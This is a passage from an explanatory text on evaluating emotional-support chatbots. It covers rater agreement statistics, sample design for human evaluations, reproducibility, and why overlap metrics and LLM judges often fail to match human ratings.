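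The 57% agreement is also lower after correcting for chance. Agreement ranged from 44% for the help-seeker's way of coping, which had four options, to 69% for resistance, which had three. If these figures describe pairs of annotators who used all the options equally often, the corresponding kappas are 0.26 and 0.54, and the average kappa for the five traits is 0.38. If the annotators used some options much more than others, the kappas would be lower.

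Even the two Fleiss' kappas aren't comparable, because raters agree more easily when the replies cover a wide range of quality. Wang and colleagues' evaluators compared each chatbot with a version of itself that had extra training, so the two replies may often have been similar. Zhu and colleagues' annotators scored systems that differed more, with averages for overall quality between 3.47 and 4.31. The same problem affects the ICC. If the variance between replies is 1 and all other variance is also 1, the ICC is 0.50. If removing the worst systems reduces the variance between replies to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.20, although the raters are just as careful as before.

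Even figures in the same paper may not be comparable. Zhu and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.65 between people's overall scores and those of an LLM judge, but this can't be compared directly with their 0.54 between people, which uses a different measure. Switching from Fleiss' kappa to weighted kappa raised Ana and Ben's result from 0.21 to 0.84. These studies also can't be ranked against *HEART*'s 0.673 for pairwise choices or the median of 0.58 between Kumar and colleagues' experts, because the tasks and measures differ.

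Labels such as "fair" and "moderate" come from a scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The labels don't depend on the number of options, the range of quality or the purpose of the test. A kappa of 0.39 may be enough to compare two systems over hundreds of contexts, but it would be far too low to decide whether a particular reply is safe to send.

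Agreement figures are most useful within a single test. If the same raters reach an agreement of 0.60 on style and 0.25 on emotional support for the same replies, and used a similar spread of scores for both, the support question probably needs revising. Rerunning a pilot on the same replies with a revised rubric and new raters can then show whether the revision helped.

### What averaging several raters achieves

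Individual raters don't have to agree closely if the test uses their average, because their separate errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from *r*, the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.33, three raters reach 0.99 / 1.66 = 0.60 and five reach 1.65 / 2.32 = 0.71.

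| Raters per reply | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Going from one rater to five adds 0.38, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.08. To find how many raters a target reliability *R* requires, the formula can be rearranged:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)).

The formula's starting value *r* should be a single-rater ICC or a similar correlation between raters, not percent agreement or an ICC for averaged ratings.

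The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. If they all give an extra point to long replies, adding raters won't remove that point from the average, so the average can be very reliable and still partly measure length.

Reliability also limits how strongly the ratings can correlate with anything else. The highest correlation to expect between two sets of scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If five raters' average has a reliability of 0.71, a perfect measure of the same quality would correlate with it at √0.71, or about 0.84. With a single rater, whose reliability would be 0.33, the limit would be √0.33, or about 0.57. Anyone who compares an automatic metric with human scores needs to know this limit, because a correlation of 0.50 is close to it with one rater per reply but well below it with five.

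### More raters or more contexts

A fifth rater makes the score of one reply more certain, but reveals nothing about how the system would answer a different user. Suppose a team measures how far system X beats system Y on a five-point scale. The gap varies from context to context with a variance of 1, because X is better with some users than with others. Individual raters' judgements of the gap in any one context also vary, with a variance of 2. A single judgement then has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 2), the same 0.33 as before. With *c* contexts and *r* raters per context, the 95% margin of error for the average gap is

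1.96 × √(1/*c* + 2/(*cr*)).

| Contexts | Raters per context | Judgements | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | ±0.54 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | ±0.37 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | ±0.33 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | ±0.28 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±0.24 |

With 40 contexts, the margin cannot fall below 0.31, however many raters are added. Two hundred contexts with one rater each give a smaller margin. When the aim is to compare systems, extra money should therefore usually go first to new contexts, which have to come from new conversations rather than further excerpts from the same 40.

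Even when each context has only one rater, the contexts can be shared among many people. The number of people matters because each may lean towards one system or another, which the formula above leaves out. If these leanings have a variance of 0.25, sharing the 200 contexts among three people widens the margin from 0.24 to 0.61, while sharing them among 20 people widens it to 0.33. With only three annotators, the results mostly reflect those people's tastes, however many replies they score.

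Some purposes need several raters per reply, such as measuring agreement, finding individual replies that no chatbot should send, or checking an automatic metric reply by reply. A reasonable design for a comparison has 200 contexts and at least 20 raters. Forty of the contexts, chosen at random, get five raters each, and the other 160 get one each. This takes 360 judgements and provides both a usable comparison and an estimate of agreement.

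### Resampling by context

The variances in that formula are unknown before a test, and real data rarely fit it neatly. Bootstrapping, the resampling method that *ProactBench* used, avoids the problem by working directly from the data. Suppose X's average leads over Y in five contexts are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2, for an overall lead of 0.4. Bootstrapping draws five of these leads at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. One draw might be 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.48. The next might be 0.6, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.16. If the averages from 10,000 draws are sorted by size, the 95% interval runs from the 250th to the 9,750th.

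When several contexts come from one conversation, the program should draw whole conversations. It can also calculate kappa or an ICC in each draw, which gives an interval for agreement. Real tests need far more than five contexts for a trustworthy interval.

An interval computed by resampling scenarios doesn't account for differences between judges. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used LLM judges to score how well chatbots hold back advice when someone wants to be heard. With one judge, GPT-5's score on a ten-point scale rose by 3.46 when the researchers told it to reflect and validate instead of advising unless asked. Resampling the scenarios gave an interval of 2.71 to 4.19. But with two judges from other companies, the score rose by only 1.67 and 1.50, well below that interval. The score rose with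 all three judges, so the direction is fairly secure, but the interval greatly understated the uncertainty about the size of the improvement.

Running the same judge again would not have revealed this. In Huang and colleagues' data, the variation between judges was about 15 times as large as the variation between two runs of one judge. The ratio may be smaller for human raters, but asking one person to score everything twice has the same limitation, because it measures only that person's consistency and doesn't show how much raters differ from one another.

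### Disagreement as noise and as difference

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each reply has one true score, which every rater reports with some error, so disagreement is noise that averaging removes. This is more plausible when a rater misreads a message or clicks the wrong button than when one person who has failed a driving test wants sympathy and another wants a plan. If half the raters give reply C a 5 and half give it a 1, the average of 3 doesn't describe anyone's opinion, even though it is reliable in the sense that another large group like them would produce much the same average.

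Huang and colleagues argue that much disagreement about emotional support is real. They put the correlation between individual people's judgements of conversational quality at about 0.45. Citing earlier research, they write that agreement stays low even with 100 ratings per item and that disagreement varies with raters' identity and culture. They conclude that no stable human standard exists for checking an evaluation method. They instead ask whether LLM judges from different families agree, whether a finding holds with other judges, and whether the method ranks older and newer models in the order already known from other evidence.

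The 0.45 doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it is the correlation between pairs of individuals. Collecting 100 ratings makes their average steadier but doesn't make any two individuals agree more. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five people who correlate at 0.45 has a reliability of 0.80. Huang and colleagues report 0.84 for five LLM judges together, compared with 0.47 to 0.63 for the judges individually, and describe this as at or above the human ceiling. But this compares five judges with one person, and five people together would come close to 0.84.

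Agreement among LLM judges also doesn't show that they measure what people value, because the judges may have learned the same preferences from similar training. When Huang and colleagues compared their judges with the ratings ESConv participants had given, the rank correlation was about 0.40, which they point out is no higher than the correlation between people. But the relevant limit is higher, because if one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.45, a perfect measure could correlate with them at up to √0.45, or 0.67. The 0.40 may also overstate the agreement, since many participants gave the same top ratings, and a rank measure that allows for ties gave only 0.15.

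Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, saying that their findings hold for LLM judges and still need a human pilot with the same rubric, using at least 30 conversations and three annotators, one of them trained in mental health. If three annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.45, their average would have a reliability of 0.71, which is good enough for a first check.

Some disagreement comes from the rubric rather than from noise or a difference in values. One of Huang and colleagues' scales measured how severely a chatbot contradicted its own character. In 222 conversations one judge gave 8 or more, and in 218 of these another gave less than 3, probably because the rubric didn't make clear whether 10 meant many contradictions or none. Averaging those scores would produce a meaningless 5, and treating them as two legitimate opinions would be just as wrong. In another test,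 rewriting a rubric so that judges had something to count reduced the spread between strong judges by 85%. Such a rewrite is worthwhile as long as the judges are still counting what the test is meant to measure.

Asking raters to judge some replies again a week or two later helps to distinguish inconsistent scoring from real differences in taste. If Ana's two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.80 but with Ben's at only 0.33, both raters may have steady but different tastes. If her two sets correlate at only 0.35, she is mostly guessing, or the question is unclear. Before seeing the scores, the team can also name the groups it expects to differ, such as people who want advice and people who want comfort. If agreement is clearly higher within the groups than between them, each group needs its own results.

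Majority votes are especially likely to hide real differences in preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer system X to system Y in every context. With five raters per context, X will win the majority vote in about 68% of contexts. With 101 raters, it will win in about 98%, although 40% of people still prefer Y. Reporting the share of individual votes avoids this problem, because X's share stays near 60% regardless of the number of raters.

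### Repeating a human evaluation

Suppose the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.71. If a team repeats its test with five new raters per reply, the old and new scores of individual replies should correlate at about 0.71. The averages for whole systems should be more stable, since they cover many replies. The result of a close comparison may still change. If the true gap between two systems is just large enough to reach significance in a test of a given size, a repeat of the same size will find a significant difference only about half the time.

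*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), by Anya Belz and colleagues, estimates that other researchers could rerun about 5% of human evaluations in language processing using the published information and without prohibitive obstacles. With help from the original researchers, the estimate rises to about 20%. Where repeats did exist, Belz and colleagues found that both the scores and the conclusions often failed to match. Huang and colleagues write that about 5% of evaluations repeat, which sounds as if the other 95% had been rerun and failed.

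ReproHum, a project in which several laboratories repeat earlier human evaluations, met the same obstacles. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) reports that only 13% of the papers the project examined had low enough barriers to repetition and enough obtainable information to be considered. All but one of the experiments selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable. The project decided instead to standardise each experiment before running it twice. The papers covered language processing in general, so the rates for emotional-support tests could differ.

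A team can remove most of these obstacles by publishing the contexts, every candidate reply, the exact screen and instructions, how it recruited and paid raters, and its rules for excluding them. Other researchers also need a file with one row per judgement, giving the context, the system, an anonymous code for the rater, the reply's position on the screen and the answer. With that file, anyone can calculate a different kappa, resample by context or check whether two groups of raters wanted different things, without running the test again.

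## Why automatic scores track these judgements poorly

The 200-context design in the previous section needs 360 human judgements, or about six hours of work at a minute each. A program can score the same replies in seconds, and it is perfectly reliable in that it gives the same reply the same score every time. But its scores have low validity for emotional support, because they mostly don't follow people's judgements.

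### Four ways to measure likeness to a reference

The two word-overlap scores from the section on reference answers, BLEU and ROUGE-L, come from machine translation and automatic summarisation. If *p*₁ is the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference and *p*₂ the share of its word pairs, then

BLEU-2 = BP × √(*p*₁ × *p*₂).

BP, the brevity penalty, keeps a one-word reply from getting a perfect score. It is 1 if the reply is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* is the reference's length and *c* is the reply's.

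For ROUGE-L, let LCS be the number of words in the longest common subsequence, which may have gaps. Precision *P* is the LCS divided by the number of words in the reply, recall *R* is the LCS divided by the number of words in the reference, and

ROUGE-L = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

*FiSMiness* (2025), an emotional-support system, uses a combined measure of this kind, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-L as recall alone. The two measures give the same score when the reply and reference are equally long. Adding ten unrelated words to reply B would leave recall at 0.90 but lower the combined score to 0.60, so a paper has to state which version it used.

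In the driving-test example, reply B differs from the reference answer only in having "does" instead of "doesn't", so its ROUGE-L was 0.90. Its BLEU-2 is only slightly lower, at √(0.900 × 0.778) = 0.84, because nine of its ten words and seven of its nine word pairs match the reference.

| Reply | Character | LCS | ROUGE-L | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warm but generic | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| B | Cruel | 9 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
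| C | Casual and specific | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Bulleted advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Fluent but cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B, the only reply that insults the user, gets by far the highest score, and the best reply scores the same as the list and the brush-off. If the program splits "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", the problem gets slightly worse, because every word of B then matches and its ROUGE-L rises to 0.96.

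Embedding similarity is meant to get past exact wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content get similar lists. The similarity of two vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖).

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore applies the same idea word by word. A language model gives every word a vector that depends on its sentence, and the program then finds the closest counterpart of each word in the other text. With *x* for the words of the reply and *y* for those of the reference,

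*P* = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),
*R* = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

and the final score combines *P* and *R* as in ROUGE-L.

Reply C should score above 0 under both measures because "stings" is close in meaning to "hard". B's score depends on the embedding model and may be too high. Older programs averaged the vectors of the separate words, and nine of the ten vectors would be identical for B and the reference, so the averages would be nearly the same. Newer models process the sentence as a whole and may pick up the missing "not". A team can quickly check its own model by scoring B and C against the reference. If B scores higher, the scores don't measure support.

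### Where the mismatch comes from

Several separate faults produce these results, and they call for different remedies.

A message can have many good replies, and a reference is only one of them. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests going to see a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while another reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both are fine, but they have no words in common, so the second gets a BLEU score of 0. Gupta and colleagues found that using more references helps, but only up to a point.

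Small words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and extra references don't help with that, because a reply with the opposite meaning still matches the original reference. Giving rare words more weight could make the problem worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that BERTScore follows human judgement better with this weighting. But "does" and "doesn't" are among the most common words in English, so swapping one for the other would affect the score even less.

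Tone depends on how words fit the situation, but none of the four formulas includes the context. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone writes that they have never felt sadder, and the reference reply is an offer to listen. A program picked the reply "i'm just so happy for you" with a row of exclamation marks. Raters gave this reply a low score, but its scores on the embedding metrics were high, perhaps because "happy" lies close to "welcome", a word in the reference.

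The reference replies may also be poor. ESConv's original replies came last in *HEART*, so a system whose replies closely match them is matching text that raters like less than what current models write.

Finally, good systems differ too little from one another. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.60 with human scores over a mixture of good and terrible replies. If the terrible ones are removed and the spread of human scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation should fall to roughly

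0.60*u* / √(1 − 0.60² + 0.60²*u*²).

Halving the spread in reply quality gives a correlation of 0.35 between the metric and human ratings, and cutting the spread to a quarter gives 0.18. The metric is exactly as good as before, but the correlation falls because the metric separated nonsensical replies from sensible ones, and no nonsensical replies remain.

### What the correlations have been

Liu and colleagues tested the metrics on replies of widely varying quality. They took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, and collected five replies to each, ranging from a line picked at random to one written by a human annotator. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department scored how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest.

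| Score compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These are rank correlations. On the Ubuntu replies, no metric did measurably better than chance. Inconsistent raters do not explain these results, because two random halves of the group ranked the replies in almost the same order, as the last row shows.

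Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" lowered BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.20, so some of the original correlation came from words that carry little meaning. BLEU-2 scores were also higher for Twitter replies close to the reference in length. Replies within about six words of the reference's length averaged 0.074 and the others 0.042, although people rated the two groups almost the same.

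The systems in that study are very old, but BLEU hasn't changed since. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.22 between BLEU and human scores for comments on computer code, even though one would expect good code comments to vary less than good replies to someone who failed a test.

*ER-EDF* (2026), which describes a system for empathetic replies to speech, reports a better result for a newer metric. Annotators chose the more empathetic of two replies, and EmoBERT, a metric based on BERTScore, scored the same reply higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the correlation between the size of EmoBERT's margin and the annotators' choices was only 0.25. If one system won most of the pairs, EmoBERT could have matched the annotators often without identifying the pairs where they preferred the other system's reply.

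### UPHELD, a test that favours the metrics

The largest recent comparison comes from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains professionally written dialogues about situations such as choosing a car, cancelling a subscription or working through a maths problem. At each turn, language models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 wrote their own version of the next line. Five raters then read the conversation so far and saw the writer's line beside a model's line, without being told where either came from.

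Raters judged whether the candidate carried the same content as the other line, whether it sounded like the same person in the same mood, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue. Two paid pilots determined the scales. Content kept five levels, but style got three because pilot participants found five confusing. Reasonableness became a yes/no question because people tended to think that a reply either made sense or didn't, and struggled to say which of two sensible replies was more reasonable.

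The researchers also included control replies, including the writer's own line reworded by GPT-4o and a random line. The reworded lines scored highest and the random ones lowest, which shows that the raters were reading the replies. They still disagreed a good deal, with an average kappa of 0.33. All five gave the same answer on about a quarter of the items.

The table shows how closely various automatic scores followed the ratings.

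| Automatic score | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| LLM judge, yes/no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random forest combining the scores | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

(The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different correlation measures for numbers, categories and yes/no answers.)

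The content and style questions ask how much a reply resembles a reference, which is what the metrics calculate. The dialogues also suit the metrics, because there are fewer good ways to explain a printer setting than to comfort someone. Even so, embedding similarity accounts for only about a third of the variation in the content ratings (0.58² = 0.34), and ROUGE-L for only about a tenth.

Reasonableness is the only question about the reply itself, so it comes closest to testing naturalness or support. Its correlation with embedding similarity was 0.01. This is limited evidence against the metric, because every language model got over 80% of the possible marks for reasonableness, which left little variation for any metric to track. On a second set of conversations, taken from a public chatbot-comparison site, the correlation was 0.28.

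Disagreement among the raters also lowers the correlations. In one analysis, ROUGE-L's correlation with ratings on the content question was 0.33 over all the data and 0.68 where the five raters were unanimous. The control replies probably account for some of that rise, because they are easy for raters to agree on and easy for a metric to score.

High likeness to the human lines doesn't mean high quality. The researchers trained a Llama model on other dialogues by the same writers. Its content and style scores were about 40% higher than those of older models, but its reasonableness score was roughly the same, so the training mainly taught it to write like those writers. GPT-4o scored below the older GPT-3.5, apparently because its replies were wordier than the human lines.

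### Preferred, with less overlap

*FACES* reports a more direct conflict between automatic scores and human judgements. On its main test set, the system scored lower than its closest rival, FIRES, on both overlap metrics, with 9.68 against 10.18 on BLEU-2 and 21.09 against 22.76 on ROUGE-L (both out of 100). Three annotators compared the two systems' replies in 450 contexts. By majority vote, they preferred *FACES* in 75.3% of contexts and FIRES in 14.0%, with ties in the rest. A second set of 300 contexts gave the same pattern.

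The system with the higher BLEU-2 score was the one people liked less. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the annotators saw only the first 15 words of each reply, while the overlap scores appear to describe full replies. The limit was meant to stop length from deciding the result. The FIRES scores on the main set also come from earlier work, so a half-point gap could reflect different tokenization.

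Switching to BERTScore wouldn't have solved the problem. It favoured *FACES* over FIRES, as the annotators did, by 87.14 to 86.26. But it put GPT-4o far ahead of *FACES*, at 95.75, and the annotators preferred *FACES* to GPT-4o in 76% of contexts. BLEU-2 got that comparison right and the other one wrong. (The 15-word cut must have hurt GPT-4o if its replies were long, because raters would have seen a sentence that stopped halfway.)

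### Scoring without a reference

A scorer that reads the conversation and the reply needs no reference answer, which removes the problem of many valid answers. The Dialog System Technology Challenge, a recurring research contest, tested such scorers, but not BLEU or ROUGE, in its twelfth edition (DSTC12). *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that students held conversations of about 15 turns with chatbots and then rated them on ten qualities. Entrants had to predict those ratings for 120 conversations, using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

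The organisers' own baseline, a small Llama model with a simple prompt, won with an average rank correlation of 0.168. It reached 0.38 for overall quality but only 0.06 for empathy, where the two competing teams' official entries got −0.08 and −0.12. With 120 conversations, chance can easily produce correlations up to about 0.18 in either direction, so none of the empathy correlations is distinguishable from chance.

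Even 0.168 overstates the agreement with human judgements, because the organisers averaged the absolute values of the correlations in case a team had scored a quality on a reversed scale. A scorer therefore got credit for rating the least trustworthy chatbots as the most trustworthy. With the signs restored, the average correlation is 0.12 for the baseline and 0.06 and 0.09 for the two teams.

The questions in the baseline's prompt also differed from the ones the students had answered. Students said whether their partner had "genuine empathy", while the model had to judge whether the chatbot showed understanding and compassion. A student who believes that software can't feel anything would answer no to the first question however kind the chatbot was. For proactivity, students judged whether the chatbot moved the conversation between topics, while the model judged whether the chatbot anticipated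 the user's needs.

Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) found that a trained scorer can generalize poorly beyond its training data. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, they trained small models on rated conversations and tested them on others from the same collection.

| Quality | Correlation on the check | Correlation on the final test |
|---|---|---|
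| Relevance | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Proactivity | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Curiosity | 0.68 | 0.09 |

The models may have overfitted, learning quirks of the training data. Several rating scales also changed, from 0 to 100 in the training data to 1 to 10 in the test, and only one person rated each conversation. A scorer validated on last year's chatbots and raters may not work on this year's.

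### Why LLM judges look good in one study and bad in another

Larger language models are now the usual substitute for human raters, but the published results seem to conflict. UPHELD's model judges did worse than embedding similarity, while other studies report near-human agreement.

UPHELD's poor result is partly due to its prompts. The researchers asked the judges whether two lines contained the same information, then also compared the answers with the style ratings, although no prompt had mentioned style. In one version, apparently because they mixed up labels, they asked whether the human writer's line sounded natural. Better prompts may not have helped, though. When the researchers gave the judges the raters' own instructions, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.36 for content and 0.21 for style.

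The judges matched human raters more often when the raters agreed with each other. The yes/no judge gave the most common human answer 93% of the time when all five raters agreed, compared with 76% when only two of the five had chosen that answer.

UPHELD also trained simple statistical models to predict the human ratings from all the automatic scores together. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best on UPHELD's own data. Compared with embedding similarity, it raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.58 to 0.63 for content, but from 0.41 to 0.61 for style. On conversations from the comparison site, however, its style correlation was only 0.04. A support vector machine, which is a simpler model, had a style correlation of 0.49 on UPHELD's data and 0.54 on the comparison site's conversations. The more flexible random forest had probably learned patterns specific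 to UPHELD's raters and dialogues.

In *ESC-Judge*, Madani and Srihari report that their automatic judge matched human annotators in 83% to 86% of decisions. The judge, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, compared two complete support conversations with the same simulated help-seeker and chose the better one on each of nine counselling skills. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and differing choices counted as a tie. Two PhD-level annotators judged 100 of the same pairs.

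The headline figures are based on very few comparisons. The researchers combined the nine skills into three groups and dropped ties, which left 27 to 29 comparisons per group. With so few, an observed match rate of 85% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about two thirds to well over 90%. Each individual skill had 71 to 88 comparisons, and the match rates varied widely. The judge matched the annotators 91% of the time on empathic understanding but 58% on whether the supporter had checked that the person was ready for deeper insight, where chance would give 50%.

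Many of the pairs were also easy to judge. The six systems were three models, each with and without a prompt based on a counselling textbook, so nine of the fifteen possible pairs compared a system that had the prompt with one that didn't. In the published example, the system with the prompt asks questions, while the one without it keeps giving numbered tips. The judge's rubric came from the same textbook. A comparison of five well-prompted current models would include far fewer pairs with such clear differences.

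### Reliable for which quality?

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, looked at seven qualities separately. Their benchmark, MentalAlign, takes 1,000 single messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the scores each model received over the 1,000 messages and calculated how well each judge's averages matched the experts', leaving out replies from the judge's own model family.

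The table gives the range across the four judges. Consistency is an intraclass correlation that is not affected by a judge's general leniency, and bias is how much higher the judge scored than the experts did.

| Quality | Consistency | Bias | Experts' averages, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
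| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

All four judges ranked the models well on guidance and informativeness. They overrated empathy by more than half a point. This does not change the ranking if every system gains equally, but it makes an absolute score such as "4.7 out of 5 for empathy" meaningless. The consistency for empathy is also uncertain because there were only nine models to rank. For GPT-4o as judge, it was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

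Badawi and colleagues conclude that automatic judges can't yet be trusted on safety and relevance. Part of the problem for safety is the lack of spread, since the experts' scores for the best and worst models were only half a point apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' averages covered almost the same range for understanding as for relevance, yet three of the four judges reached 0.79 or more on understanding. Whatever the cause, these figures don't justify using a judge to detect unsafe replies.

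A judge that ranks systems well can be poor at scoring single replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a consistency of 0.92 for informativeness, but its typical error on a single reply was about 0.9 points, even after allowing for its bias. Such errors largely cancel out when averaged over 1,000 replies, but averaging doesn't help to find the one reply in a hundred that would hurt someone.

The human scores also have limits. The experts took five to ten minutes for each conversation, or about four to nine seconds for each of the 70 scores. The reported total of 80 to 170 hours suggests that only one expert scored each conversation. If so, there is no way to tell whether a second expert would have agreed with the first any more than the judges did.

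The table sets these results side by side.

| Study | What the judge compared or scored | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | One line against a reference | Five raters | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.40 for content with two of the judges |
| Mendonça and colleagues | A whole conversation, with a small model | The user's own rating | Correlation of 0.06 for empathy |
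| Madani and Srihari | Two whole conversations | Two annotators | 83% to 86% match, without ties |
| Badawi and colleagues | System averages over 1,000 replies | Psychiatric experts | Consistency of 0.84 to 0.91 for empathy |
| *FACES* | Two replies cut to 15 words | Majority of three annotators | 75% match, kappa 0.32 |

Automatic scores agree with human ratings more closely when averaged over many replies than on single replies, and more closely on clear contrasts than on close calls. Dropping ties also raises agreement, since the judge and the human rater are most likely to disagree on them. Percentage agreement can make a judge look better than it is when one system wins most of the time. In *FACES*, the annotators and the judge both favoured the same system in at least three quarters of contexts, so they would have agreed 63% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 75% therefore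 gives a kappa of only 0.32. This 75% and the 78.7% in *HEART* don't show that the two judges are about equally good.

### When a judge can stand in for raters

An automatic judge should be tested on the task it will be used for, with the same rubric, similar contexts and current systems. The team can start with the 40 contexts that five people rated in the earlier design. Across these contexts, the team compares how often one rater's pick matches the most common pick of the other four with how often the judge's pick does. If people match 70% of the time and the judge 68%, the judge is about as good as one more rater. If the judge matches only 50% of the time, it isn't, even if its published results are good. Forty contexts leave a wide margin of error, so the team should rate another hundred or so in the same way before relying on the result.

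A check of an automatic judge against human ratings has to cover each aspect separately. Kumar and colleagues' best judge, for example, was good at assessing whether a reply encouraged the person to say more but bad at assessing whether it was dismissive. The check should also separate contexts where the two replies are close in quality from those where one is clearly better, because the close ones decide which of two good systems wins. Swapping the order of the replies shows how many of the judge's verdicts depend on position.

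Even a decent automatic judge saves less human work than people expect. In an invented example, a judge compares systems X and Y in 2,000 contexts and picks X in 70% of them. Human raters judge a random 200 of these contexts. In this sample, the judge picks X in 71% of contexts and the raters pick it in 62%, so the judge overstates X's share by 9 points. Subtracting those 9 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 61% for all 2,000 contexts.

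The precision of that estimate depends on how often the judge and the raters agree about individual contexts. If they agree on 80%, the margin of error is ±6.4 points, compared with ±6.7 from the 200 human judgements alone. Giving the judge's verdicts less weight reduces the margin to about ±5.7, which is still a small gain for 1,800 extra comparisons. If they agreed on 95% of contexts and their shares differed by only 3 points, the margin would be about ±3.7, which would make the judge worth using.

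Automatic judges are therefore most useful for frequent rough checks during development, where a wrong verdict does little harm and the next human test will catch it. They can also check every reply, which people can't, and flag doubtful ones for a person to review. Human raters should still make the final comparison and any decision about harmful replies.

### What the simple metrics are still good for

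ROUGE-L is useful when a team needs to know how closely the wording of two texts matches. Published datasets such as ESConv may be in a model's training data, and a long reply that scores 0.95 against the original supporter's words is almost certainly a copy. Teams can also use ROUGE-L to find near-identical candidates before a best-of-five test, where they would split the vote.

Metrics can also detect sameness across replies, which raters who see one reply at a time can't notice. Distinct-2 divides the number of different word pairs in a set of replies by the total number of pairs. Reply A contains 16 word pairs, all different, so on its own it scores 1. If a chatbot sent reply A to twenty users, only 16 of the 320 pairs would be different, and the score would be 0.05. Self-BLEU compares each of a system's replies with its others, and a high score means that they share a lot of wording.

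Jin and colleagues use metrics for *EmoStance* as diagnostics, not as substitutes for human preference. Their system came out close to the reference answers, but it was neither the most varied of those tested nor the least generic. The human comparisons, which it won, didn't show this. However, their count of generic replies includes any reply of four tokens or fewer, so it would also flag a well-judged "Ouch. What happened?" if punctuation marks weren't counted as tokens.

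Automatic scores can also help catch regressions, faults that an update introduces by accident. After each update, the team runs the same 200 contexts and measures how similar each new reply is to the previous version's. A low score means only that the reply has changed, so someone reads the 20 that changed most and decides whether they got worse. That person should also read 20 of the others, picked at random, because a change from "it doesn't mean you're stupid" to "it does mean you're stupid" would barely lower the score.
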